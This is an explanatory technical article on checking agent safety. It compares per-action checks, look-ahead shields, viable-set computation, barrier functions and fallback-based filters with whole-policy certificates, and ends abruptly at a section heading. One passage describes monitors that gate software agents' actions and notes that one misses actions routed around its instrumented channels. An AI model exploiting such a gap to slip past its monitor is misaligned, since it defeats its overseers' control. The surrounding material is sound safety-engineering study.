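# Certifying whole policies versus checking individual actions one at a time

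## Two ways to check an agent: each action or the whole policy

In control engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. An aircraft autopilot is an agent, and so is a program that reads files and sends messages for its user. Engineers who want an agent to obey a safety rule can check it in two ways. They can test each action just before the agent carries it out and block those that fail, which is called an action check. Or they can prove beforehand that the agent's policy, meaning its complete way of behaving, never breaks the rule. This proof is called a policy certificate.

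The choice matters mainly because harm often comes later than the action that caused it. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) describe this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. An action can break no constraint now and still steer a system into states where nothing can prevent a failure. In their example, a driver approaching stopped traffic presses the accelerator, which causes no immediate collision but can use up the distance needed for braking. Whether a test of single actions accounts for such delayed harm depends on what it tests.

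### States, actions, policies and rules

A state is a description of the agent and its surroundings that is detailed enough to determine what can happen next. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a map of square cells. The state is the drone's cell, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and a south-westerly wind can carry the drone into a neighbouring cell instead of the intended one.

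A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it may meet. It can be a table, a hand-written program or a neural network. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define a policy broadly, as a function from the whole path so far to a probability distribution over actions, so it may depend on the past and choose at random. In reinforcement learning, a learner keeps revising the policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a numerical score that follows each action.

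To reason about consequences before they occur, an analyst needs an environment model, which specifies the states that can follow each action. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and known probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any history that affects what happens next. Analysts who lack reliable probabilities, or who want a rule to hold without exception, keep only the list of possible next states. Könighofer and colleagues treat the result as a game in which an opponent picks the outcome of every action, so unlikely outcomes count as much as likely ones.

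The simplest safety rules are sets of forbidden states, such as the cells that buildings occupy. Other rules concern sequences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. This rule also becomes a set of forbidden states if the state includes the time since the last switch, and a standard construction converts safety rules in general in the same way.

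### Safety and progress

A rule of this kind covers only half of what people want from an agent. In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Manolios and Trefler credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with distinguishing safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The drone needs both, because it must eventually reach its destination without ever hitting a building.

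*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into the set. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies it, so no finite record can show a violation. "Answer every request within five time units" is a safety property, although it sounds like a demand for progress, because no later answer can make up for a missed deadline.

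Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel without a crash" combines a safety property, never crashing, with a liveness property, eventually delivering the parcel. A safety proof uses a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that falls as the system runs and cannot fall forever.

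Doing nothing is safe only for a system that can halt without consequences. The newsletter Computer Things remarks that a system satisfies all safety properties if it just sits there and does nothing. This is true of some programs, but a car at speed keeps moving whatever its controller does or omits. Software has such cases too. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a rule that nobody may have to wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Where doing nothing is safe, a check that blocks everything passes any test of safety but is useless. Checks therefore also need to be measured by their permissiveness, which is how much safe behaviour they leave untouched.

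### The next-step check

The simplest action check, a next-step check, tests only whether the state right after the action is allowed. Let B be the set of forbidden states, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states that may directly follow action a in state s. The action passes if no member of Post(s, a) is in B. The check is run at every step and requires knowing only the action's immediate effects. In computer security it may need even less, such as just the name of the file that a program is about to open.

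Schneider analysed a large family of mechanisms that work this way, including firewalls and the parts of an operating system that guard access to files. Each one watches a program's steps and terminates the program if the next step would break the rule. By definition, these mechanisms have no information about the program's future steps or about other runs it might have produced. (The "security policy" in his title means a rule about acceptable runs, not an agent's policy.) He showed that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those, since they cannot enforce the waiting-time rule.

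A next-step check can still take into account actions from much earlier. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file, and a monitor enforces this by recording only whether a file read has occurred. The check's limitation is that it tests only one state into the future.

### The look-ahead check

A stricter action check, which we can call a look-ahead check, also tests whether the agent can still keep the rule afterwards. An action passes only if, from every state in Post(s, a), some policy avoids B forever. Könighofer and colleagues define a safe action the same way, requiring that the agent be able to stay in safe states whatever the environment does. The check may therefore block an action whose harm would come only many steps later. It keeps the agent inside the viable set, which contains the states from which some policy stays safe,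 and out of dead ends, where no violation has occurred yet but every policy leads to one.

The definition of a safety property does not by itself identify the states from which a violation is physically unavoidable. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a run has violated the rule only when no continuation satisfies it, and physically impossible continuations count. A car ten metres from a wall at full speed has not yet violated a rule against collisions, because one can write down a sequence of states in which it stands still a moment later. Only a model of how cars move can rule out every such sequence, so a look-ahead check needs an environment model that reaches indefinitely far ahead, while a next-step check needs one that covers a single step.

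Most of the work can take place before the agent starts. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield, a component that blocks or replaces proposed actions, from the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. At each step, the shield only has to test whether the action leads outside a set of states that the earlier analysis marked as safe. The model can be coarse, with finitely many states where the real environment has infinitely many, as long as it is conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. Designers may leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature and the location of the goal in Könighofer and colleagues' discussion of the drone.

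*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) states the idea for rules about whole histories. It gives each complete run a score ρ, which is negative if the run violates the specification. The failure set contains every history for which ρ will be negative whatever actions the agent takes later. A filter that keeps the agent out of this set guarantees a score of at least zero for any policy that pursues the agent's task, and it intervenes only when that policy would otherwise violate the specification.

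### The policy certificate

A policy certificate covers a complete policy rather than a single action. Given the policy, an environment model and a set of starting states, the prover shows once, before use, that every run the policy can produce from those states avoids B. The prover must know the environment as far ahead as a look-ahead check requires, and must also know the policy itself.

In an MDP, the claim usually allows for a small risk. Heck and colleagues call a policy safe if the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the initial state is at most a threshold ν. This probability has a single value once the policy is fixed, because the MDP then becomes a Markov chain, a process with random transitions but no choices.

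Proof-carrying code is a close counterpart in computer security, and Schneider contrasts it with monitoring. A supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is correct, the program needs no monitor while it runs.

### Resemblances that mislead

A next-step check and a look-ahead check have the same interface. Each takes a state and a proposed action and returns an approval or a refusal, and after a refusal something has to replace the blocked action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in control engineering, the safety filter, in which a monitor computes a safety margin and a fallback policy supplies a safe action when the margin is too small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control for machines that act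 in the physical world, describes the same division of labour, in which a learned policy proposes actions and an independent mechanism authorises them.

The outer form of a software agent's guard reveals little about how far into the future its verdicts reach. In *StepSafe* (2026), a monitor receives the task, the access rules, part of the record so far and one proposed action, and returns a verdict of continue, ask or stop. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) routes the actions of a whole fleet of agents through a common enforcement point before they take effect, whatever model or prompt produced them, but it misses actions that bypass the instrumented channels. Neither design settles how far ahead a verdict reaches, so one has to study how the guard arrives at it or bring the agent to a state where the two kinds of check disagree.

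Internally, the look-ahead check has more in common with the policy certificate, since both rest on a claim about the entire future. Both are therefore only as good as the model behind that claim. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees hold relative to its model, and that a shield cannot prevent a harm whose causes the model omits. Alshiekh and colleagues include the same condition in the game that defines their shield. If the environment does something that the simplified model excludes, the game counts as won from then on, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model.

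When a look-ahead check approves an action, it means the agent will still have at least one safe path afterward. The agent may not take that path, so the check has to run again at every later step. A policy certificate proves that a particular policy will always take a safe path from every starting state the proof covers.

### One fixed policy, or any proposer

A certificate therefore applies to only one policy. If engineers retrain the agent, the result is a different policy, which the old proof does not cover. A look-ahead check, by contrast, is defined without reference to what proposes the action. Heck and colleagues therefore call shields policy-agnostic and contrast them with methods that train a policy and a certificate together. The guarantee in Alshiekh and colleagues holds during and after learning, however slowly the agent learns. Action checks can also require the proposer to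 supply a proof. In a suggester-verifier agent, an untrusted part must submit one with each action.

Alshiekh and colleagues point out a drawback of this independence for shields that replace unsafe actions after the learner has chosen them. Because the shield corrects the learner's mistakes, the learner may never stop making them, and the trained policy can still choose unsafe actions. The shield then has to stay in place for as long as the agent operates.

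Both approaches can be described in terms of policies, because an agent combined with its check is also a policy. Heck and colleagues therefore treat the check, or shield, as a function that turns any policy into another. Their strongest safety guarantee requires every policy this function produces to be safe. A proof that a shield meets this standard covers all shielded policies at once, whereas an ordinary certificate covers one policy.

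The definitions leave three practical questions open. The first is when a next-step check protects as well as a look-ahead check. Engineers have good reason to prefer the next-step check in those cases because it needs the least knowledge and computation. The second is how much computation a look-ahead check needs where a next-step check falls short, and how many safe actions it blocks because its model is coarse. The third is what a certificate adds that would justify losing the freedom to change the policy, if a look-ahead check can already keep an arbitrary proposer safe.

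## How a next-step check leads to a dead end, and which sets of states prevent it

A car heading for a wall shows how a next-step check can approve every action on the way to an unavoidable crash. The car is d cells from the wall and has speed v. At each step it lowers its speed by one, keeps it the same or raises it by one, but the speed can't go below zero. The car then moves forward v cells, using the new value of v. It crashes if d falls below zero, so every state with d of zero or more is allowed. The next-step check approves any action that leads to an allowed state.

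The car starts at rest 15 cells from the wall, in state (15, 0). Four accelerations take it to (14, 1), (12, 2), (9, 3) and (5, 4), and the check approves each one because the distance stays positive. The controller then brakes as hard as it can, and the car passes through (2, 3) to (0, 2). It is now at the wall with speed 2. Braking again only lowers the speed to 1, so the car moves one more cell and crashes. The mistake was the fourth acceleration, which the check approved when the car was still nine cells from the wall.

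### Braking distance and the viable set

Under full braking, a car with speed v moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 1, for a total of v(v − 1)/2 cells. No other sequence of actions stops the car in a shorter distance, because full braking makes the speed at every later step as low as possible. A state is therefore viable exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. A car with speed 3 needs three cells to stop, so (9, 3) is viable with six cells to spare. A car with speed 4 needs six, so (5, 4) is one cell short and is a dead end.

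A check against this set blocks the fourth acceleration and allows the other two actions. The car can hold speed 3 for two more steps, through (6, 3) and (3, 3), then brake through (1, 2) to (0, 1) and stop at the wall. It arrives after seven steps, and no safe policy gets there sooner.

### How far a finite look-ahead must see

Simulating a few steps before approving an action prevents the dead end only if the simulation runs far enough ahead. Suppose a check approves an action only if the car can take it and then choose further actions that keep it out of the wall for N steps in total. With N = 3, this check still approves the fourth acceleration, because the car can accelerate to (5, 4) and brake through (2, 3) to (0, 2) without a crash. One step later, when the car is already in the dead end, the check rejects every action, since all three-step continuations from (5, 4) end in the wall.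 With N = 4, the simulation reaches the crash, so the check blocks the acceleration.

The number of steps the check must simulate depends on the car's speed. If an action brings the car to speed w with one cell too few for braking, the car crashes w − 1 steps after that action, so the check has to simulate w steps. A car that can reach speed 10 needs a ten-step look-ahead. If the car has no top speed and the track is long enough, no fixed number of steps is enough. A finite look-ahead is sound only if its designer knows how long a dead end can last before a violation occurs.

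*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) makes this objection to an earlier method in which neighbouring agents merge their shields as they meet. That method computes each shield by looking ahead a fixed number of steps, so it gives no lasting guarantee. Probabilistic logic shielding, which needs no complete model of the environment, has the same limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) notes that it typically looks only one or a few steps ahead, and extends its reach by training an estimator of the probability that a whole multi-step course of action will finish safely. Because this estimate is learned, it can be wrong in ways that a proof rules out.

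### Deleting dead ends until none is left

The braking-distance formula is special to the car, but a general procedure finds the viable set of any system with finitely many states. Let W₀ be the set of all allowed states. In the first round, delete every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome outside W₀, and call what remains W₁. In the next round, apply the same test with W₁ in place of W₀. In symbols,

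Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ }.

The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing, and the remaining set is called W. It must eventually stop because every earlier round removes at least one state and there are only finitely many states. A single action must keep all possible outcomes inside the set because the agent has to choose its action before it sees the outcome.

On the 15-cell track with a top speed of 5, the procedure finds the braking distances without being given the formula. The table gives the smallest distance at which each speed survives.

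| States remaining | Speed 0 or 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | Speed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ (allowed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| W₂ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| W₃ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| W₄ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

A fifth round changes nothing, so W₄ is the viable set. Each Wₖ contains the states from which the agent can guarantee at least k more steps without a violation. An N-step look-ahead therefore checks against the set that remains after N − 1 rounds, and a next-step check uses W₀. The third round removes the state (5, 4), so a look-ahead needs at least four steps to reject it.

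### Why the resulting check is safe and blocks no safe policy

The check against W approves action a in state s if every member of Post(s, a) lies in W. Suppose the agent starts in W. Because the last round deleted nothing, every state in W has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in W, so the check approves at least one action in each of these states. Every approved action leads to a state in W, so the agent stays in W and always has an approved action. W contains only allowed states, so the run never breaks the rule. This holds for every proposer because the argument assumes nothing about how the agent chooses among the approved actions.

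W also leaves out no viable state. Suppose the procedure deletes a state in round k. Each action from that state has a possible outcome that is either forbidden or was deleted in an earlier round. If such an outcome occurs at every step, the run moves to states with ever lower round numbers and reaches a forbidden one within k steps. This can happen under any policy, including one that remembers the whole past. Every allowed state outside W is therefore a dead end, and W is exactly the viable set.

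The check never blocks an action taken by a safe policy, meaning one that never breaks the rule, whatever the environment does. If the check blocks an action, that action has a possible outcome outside W. From there the environment can force a violation no matter how the policy continues, so a policy that takes the action is not safe.

Safety alone requires only a controlled invariant set, which is a set of allowed states where each state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The car's states with speed 0 or 1 form such a set. Checking actions against it prevents every crash, but the trip to the wall then takes 15 steps instead of seven. W avoids this delay because it contains every controlled invariant set. Each state in such a set has an action that stays within the set, so no round of deletion can remove that state.

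Brorholt and colleagues give the corresponding result for shields. Among all the shields that enforce a rule, one is the most permissive, and it allows every action that at least one of the others allows. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, adds that this shield needs no memory of how the agent reached its current state, and that computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

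Rules that require progress have no such most permissive check. Suppose a delivery drone can wait at any point without making delivery impossible. A check that approves every wait lets the drone wait forever. A check that allows at most ten waits in a row guarantees progress but blocks a policy that waits eleven times and then delivers the parcel. The proof above works only because a policy that avoids dead ends at every step keeps the safety rule.

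### When a next-step check is enough

A next-step check keeps an agent within the rule from every allowed starting state exactly when the set of allowed states is controlled invariant. In that case the first round deletes nothing, W equals W₀, and the two checks are the same. Otherwise, some allowed state has no action that is certain to stay within the rule, and an agent that starts there may violate it on its first step. The next-step check is still sufficient for an agent that starts elsewhere if approved actions never lead to such a state.

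Many rules in computer security pass this test. In Schneider's example, a program must not send a message after it has read a file. Not sending always keeps this rule, and so does terminating the program, so no state is a dead end. His waiting-time rule fails the test because there may be no action that prevents a violation in the last moment before the deadline. A drone that can hover in still air passes the test, but it may fail if wind can push it into a building while it hovers.

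Designers can also change the rule so that a next-step check is enough. For the car, replacing d ≥ 0 with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 would do this. The run-time check against W has the same form. It compares the next state with a set, and all the reasoning about the future went into choosing that set.

### The continuous-time version

Control theorists developed the same ideas for systems that change continuously. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo gave the basic condition for a set to be invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. For a closed set and a differential equation with unique solutions, the set is invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point points inwards or along the boundary. If an agent controls the system, then under suitable smoothness conditions the agent can keep it inside the set if some available control gives such a velocity at each boundary point.

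Let d now be a continuous distance, and let b be the greatest rate at which the brakes can reduce the speed v. The set d ≥ 0 fails Nagumo's condition, because when a moving car is at the wall, d keeps decreasing whatever the brakes do. The set d ≥ v²/(2b) satisfies the condition. On its boundary, full braking reduces d and the braking distance v²/(2b) at the same rate, so the car stays on the boundary until it stops at the wall. In discrete time, testing only the boundary states is not enough, because a single step can take the system from the interior across the boundary.

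Jean-Pierre Aubin built a general theory on this basis and set it out in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. The theory's central object is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one evolution of the system satisfies the constraints forever. This set corresponds to W when the agent alone decides among the possible evolutions. If an opponent influences some of them, the definition must require a control that works against every disturbance. The theory also defines an invariance kernel, the set of states from which every possible evolution satisfies the constraints. An agent in the invariance kernel needs no check. For the car, the invariance kernel is empty, since constant acceleration leads to a crash from any distance.

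Franco Blanchini's 1999 survey, *Set Invariance in Control*, covers results of this kind and their uses in controller design. Much of that literature uses simple sets, such as ellipsoids and polyhedra, because the exact viable set is often too complicated to describe. Checking actions against a simple invariant set inside the viable set still keeps the system safe, but it also blocks some harmless actions.

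A control barrier function turns Nagumo's condition into a test that applies throughout the safe set. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In a common version, a control passes the check if it keeps the rate of change of h at or above −κh, where κ is a positive constant. h can then shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never becomes negative. On the boundary, where h is zero, the test only requires that h not decrease, which is Nagumo's condition.

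For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) limits the acceleration to at most −b + bκh/v, so the car can speed up when it is far from the boundary but must brake fully once it gets there. A safety filter typically applies the approved control closest to the proposed one, so it intervenes gradually. Finding h is difficult. If an engineer chose h = d, the condition would become v ≤ κd. This condition does not involve the acceleration, so if a state violated it, no control could restore it at that moment.

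### Shields: the construction applied to learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues use the deletion procedure to protect a reinforcement learner. They describe the safety rule as an automaton, a finite diagram of states and transitions in which some states mark a violation. A second automaton describes what the designers know about the environment. Each position of the safety game is a pair of states, one from each automaton. Each turn, the environment picks an observation that the second automaton permits, and then the agent picks an action. The agent wins if no violation ever occurs.

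A position survives a round of deletion if, for each observation the environment may pick, some action leads to another surviving position. The positions that remain after the last round form the winning region, which is the viable set of the game. The shield tests each action against this set.

The hot-water tank in their paper shows what such a shield does. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. The game has 602 positions, and from some of them the agent cannot win. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the inflow could add 6 litres before the valve may close again. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve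 open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it earlier could empty the tank during the next three seconds.

A shield can be placed before or after the learner. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield comes first and gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In effect, the learner trains in a modified environment without the unsafe actions. In post-posed shielding, the shield comes after the learner and replaces the chosen action with a safe one if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. To leave more of the choice to the learner, the designers can have it rank actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

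When the shield substitutes another action for the one the learner proposed, the designers must decide what reward to assign to the proposed action. If they assign a penalty, the learner gets evidence against the action without carrying it out. If they assign the reward that the substitute earned, the learner has no reason to avoid the unsafe action. Even with penalties, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place either way.

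Alshiekh and colleagues prove both halves of the earlier result for their shields, but the second half, that the shield blocks no safe policy, applies only to policies that are safe in every environment the model covers. If the shield blocks an action, then some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far would give a nonzero probability of violation, whatever the learner did next. The real environment may be a different one. In the tank, the level might happen to stay the same for a second after a blocked action, so the action would have done no harm. A coarser model covers more environments, so fewer policies may be safe in all of them.

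### Proving in advance that a safe action exists

A check that blocks an action must leave another one available. Logicians call a rule realizable if the system can follow it whatever inputs the environment supplies. Satisfiability is weaker, since it requires only that some combination of inputs and outputs satisfies the rule. "Never hit the pedestrian" is satisfiable as long as the pedestrian might stay on the pavement, but it is realizable only if the car can avoid her wherever she may walk. In the deletion procedure, a rule is realizable from a given starting state exactly when that state survives every round. If the state is deleted, no action check can guarantee that the system follows the rule from there.

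Some shields skip this procedure. Their designers write down conditions that each action must meet, and during operation a solver program searches for an action that meets them all. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Corsi and colleagues point out that in some states no action may meet every condition, and that a default such as stopping is not always feasible. They define a proper shield as one that returns an acceptable action for every observation and every state of its own memory. Before deployment, a proof procedure determines whether the shield can always return an acceptable action, even if an opponent chooses the observation and the memory state. If it can't, the designers have to revise the system or its requirements.

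This offline proof checks whether every state that meets the written conditions has an acceptable action, just as the first round of deletion does for the states in W₀. It does not repair the conditions if some state lacks one. If every state has one, conditions that cover one step can protect the agent indefinitely.

The robot in Kim and colleagues' main example turns and moves by at most a fixed amount at each step, so conditions on the next movement can rule out collisions. With these conditions alone, the robot oscillated in place, so a second rule forbids it from repeating an action in a position where it recently took that action. The two kinds of rule can conflict when the only collision-free movements are ones the robot has just tried. For one setting of the second rule, none of 500 test runs reached such a state, but the proof procedure showed that one was possible. Tests can miss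 such states because they sample only the runs an agent tends to produce, while a proof of realizability must also cover runs it rarely or never produces.

Proofs of this kind are harder with continuous quantities than in a finite game. If a rule can refer back to earlier values without limit, the procedure may never finish. Kim and colleagues restrict the rules to cases in which the current state and action fully determine the next values of the relevant quantities, and they prove that the procedure always terminates for this class. The restriction excludes environments where those quantities change at random.

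### When the check cannot see the whole state

The proofs so far assume that the check has access to the current state. Without it, the check may approve an action only if the action is safe in every state that fits the available information. Suppose the car's sensors report one step late and the check keeps no record of the last action. If the sensors report (12, 2), the current state could be (11, 1), (10, 2) or (9, 3). Accelerating would be safe in the first two but fatal in (9, 3), so the check has to block it. With a record of the last action, the check could compute the current state exactly from the report, because nothing in this example is random.

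Cano Córdoba describes a general construction for observations delayed by a known number of steps. It starts from the shield for no delay and extends the delay one step at a time, approving at each stage only the actions that are safe in every state the agent could have reached in the meantime. Whether any action remains can depend on what the agent remembers. In one of his examples, action b may be unsafe if the agent has just taken a, and a may be unsafe if it has just taken b. An agent that remembers its last action can safely repeat it, but an agent without this memory has no safe choice, so a state that is viable with full information can be a dead end with less.

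Missing information can also undermine a proof of realizability, because the proof is about sensor readings. Kim and colleagues' robot measures distances in a finite number of directions, and it collided a few times in their tests despite a realizable shield. They attribute these collisions to the robot's partial view of its surroundings and expect more sensors to prevent them.

When several agents each see only part of the situation, one agent's safety can also depend on what another does. Brorholt and colleagues consider a line of cars in which each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and must keep that gap safe. No shield can guarantee this for any car but the rearmost, because the car behind may run into it. After such a collision, the car comes to a halt beyond its driver's control and may hit the car in front. Observing the gap behind does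 not help, because the car still cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. Each car's shield is therefore allowed to assume that the car behind will not hit it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this. Because these assumptions run in one direction along the line, designers can build the shields one after another, and the cars need not communicate on the road.

Other cases require the agents to divide up the safe behaviour beforehand. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a condition that such local shields must meet: every combination of locally approved actions has to be one that a central shield with full information would approve. For example, suppose two cars that cannot communicate approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Either may safely cross if the other waits. If both shields approved crossing,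 the cars could collide, so at least one shield must forbid it, even when the other car happens to be waiting.

### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee above applies to the model from which the designer computed W. Suppose the car's brakes can fail once, so that a single braking step leaves the speed unchanged. A check that ignores this lets the car coast to (3, 3), which satisfies d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. If the brakes fail there, the car moves to (0, 3), where even full braking needs three more cells, so it crashes. If the model includes the failure, the required distance rises to v(v + 1)/2 until the failure happens, because the worst time for it is the first braking step. Under this model the car must begin to brake at (6, 3).

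Adding every conceivable failure to the model does not solve the problem. If the brakes may fail any number of times, the opponent in the construction can make them fail at every step, so the procedure deletes every state in which the car is moving and the check keeps the car parked. Adding probabilities to the model can avoid this, because a rule that permits a small risk can disregard an endless series of failures if it is unlikely enough. The designer then needs to know the probabilities, and usually has to estimate them from data.

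In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields that account for errors in such estimates. A shield that treats each estimate as exact can fall short of the required safety level, as often happened in their experiments when data were scarce. They compute an interval for each transition probability and assume the worst values within the intervals. They prove that the resulting shield always leaves a permitted choice and that every policy it permits meets the required safety level for all values in the intervals. They also show that, under some further conditions, a shield based on exact worst-case risks allows as much reward as the best policy that is safe for all those values. Both halves of the earlier proof therefore have counterparts here, provided that the true probabilities lie in the intervals. In the experiments,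 the intervals were built to contain all the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence.

Data alone can establish only so much about W, because the deletion procedure depends only on which outcomes are possible, and samples cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. By the interval formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 trials may have a probability of up to 0.37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence for that one transition. More trials lower this bound but never bring it to zero. Their method therefore also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. With a known minimum, enough data can rule out unseen outcomes at a given confidence level.

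Even when the guarantee holds, scarce data can make the intervals so wide that no shield meets the required safety level, and the method produces none. With somewhat more data, a shield exists but rules out many rewarding policies. It becomes less restrictive as the intervals narrow. In the experiments, the samples came from a simulator and covered every action in every state, including dangerous ones. Using a simulator avoids real harm during data collection, but the guarantee applies to the real environment only if the simulator reproduces the real safety-relevant probabilities.

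Without a simulator, an agent has to learn the model in the environment where it can do damage. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent explores and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. The shield may be overly cautious at first. The difficulties they name are deciding when to recompute the shield and balancing exploration against safety. These are connected, because a shield that blocks an action for lack of data also keeps the agent from collecting the data that could show the action is harmless.

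## Checking each action against a certified fallback policy

Computing the viable set requires analyzing every state the system might enter, which is often impractical. Bastani (2019) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* that the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the state. The problem is worse for a robot that must handle unfamiliar surroundings, because its state must also include the positions of obstacles.

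One kind of action check takes less computation because it relies on a single trusted policy. Engineers choose a simple fallback policy, such as braking to a halt, and prove in advance that it is safe when started from any of a small set of states. During operation, the check allows a proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards.

### The algorithm

The designers supply a model that predicts the next state, a fallback policy, a number of steps N and a terminal set T. T contains only allowed states, and the fallback never leaves it once inside, so T is a controlled invariant set with a known controller. For the car heading for a wall, T can be the set of states in which the car is parked. Each time the agent proposes an action, the check does the following:

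1. It simulates the action to find the next state.
2. From that state, it simulates the fallback for up to N steps.
3. It approves the action if every simulated state is allowed and the fallback reaches T.
4. Otherwise, it refuses the action and runs the fallback for one step.

The agent may then propose again, even right after a refusal. Bastani calls this procedure model predictive shielding. It simulates at most N + 1 steps per decision, and designers can safely add a time limit if they treat an unfinished simulation as a refusal.

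This check requires the simulation to end in T, unlike the finite look-ahead of the previous section. If N is too small, the check rejects some safe actions, but it never approves a fatal one.

### Why a safe action always remains

A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting there, obeys the rule and reaches T within N steps. The proof first shows that one step of the fallback from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a short version of the argument.

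Let s₀ be a recoverable state, and let s₁, s₂, …, s_N be the states through which the fallback takes the system. All of them are allowed, and s_N lies in T. If the fallback continued from s₁, it would take the system through s₂, …, s_N and then to one new state, s_N₊₁. Because s_N lies in T and the fallback never leaves T, s_N₊₁ also lies in T. The fallback therefore succeeds from s₁, so s₁ is recoverable.

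The rest of the argument is by induction over the steps of the run. If the current state is recoverable, the next one is too. When the proposed action passes the check, the simulation has shown that it leads to a recoverable state. When it fails, the fallback takes one step, which also leads to a recoverable state. A run that starts in a recoverable state therefore never breaks the rule, and the fallback's action is a safe option at every step. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility, because a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next.

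The recoverable states form a controlled invariant set, so they all lie in the viable set. Nobody has to compute the recoverable set explicitly, since the simulation tests one state at a time. Only the claim that the fallback never leaves T needs a proof in advance.

The induction depends on three assumptions:

- **The run starts in a recoverable state.** If someone switches the check on when the car is already in the dead end (5, 4), no fallback can help.
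- **The model predicts correctly, or its error has a known bound.** If an action can have several outcomes, the fallback must succeed from all of them, so a single simulation is not enough.
- **The fallback works when called.** Brakes that respond in the simulation but fail on the road invalidate the step of the proof that deals with refusals. The same is true of a fallback that takes a second longer to engage than the model predicts.

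### The price of a weak fallback

Suppose the fallback policy alternates between braking and holding the car's speed, braking first. From speed v, the car moves v − 1 cells while braking and another v − 1 while holding, then v − 2 cells twice, and so on. It needs v(v − 1) cells to stop, twice the distance of full braking, so the check approves only actions that lead to states with d ≥ v(v − 1).

Suppose the car is at (6, 3) and its controller proposes holding the speed. The next state would be (3, 3), which is viable, but from there the alternating fallback would take the car to (1, 2) and then into the wall. The check therefore rejects the action, and the fallback brakes, taking the car to (4, 2).

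On the 15-cell track, the fastest trip that this check permits takes eight steps instead of seven. The loss grows with distance from the wall. At 90 cells, the check permits a speed of at most 10, while the viable set permits 13. Far from the wall, the highest permitted speed approaches 71 per cent (1/√2) of the highest viable speed. If the fallback were full braking and N were at least the car's top speed, the recoverable states would be exactly the viable set.

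A weak fallback restricts the agent even if it never runs, because the filter approves an action only if the fallback could keep the system safe afterwards. The filter can therefore block an action even though the agent's own policy might have continued safely. In their review *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify this as a common source of unnecessary interventions.

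### The Simplex architecture

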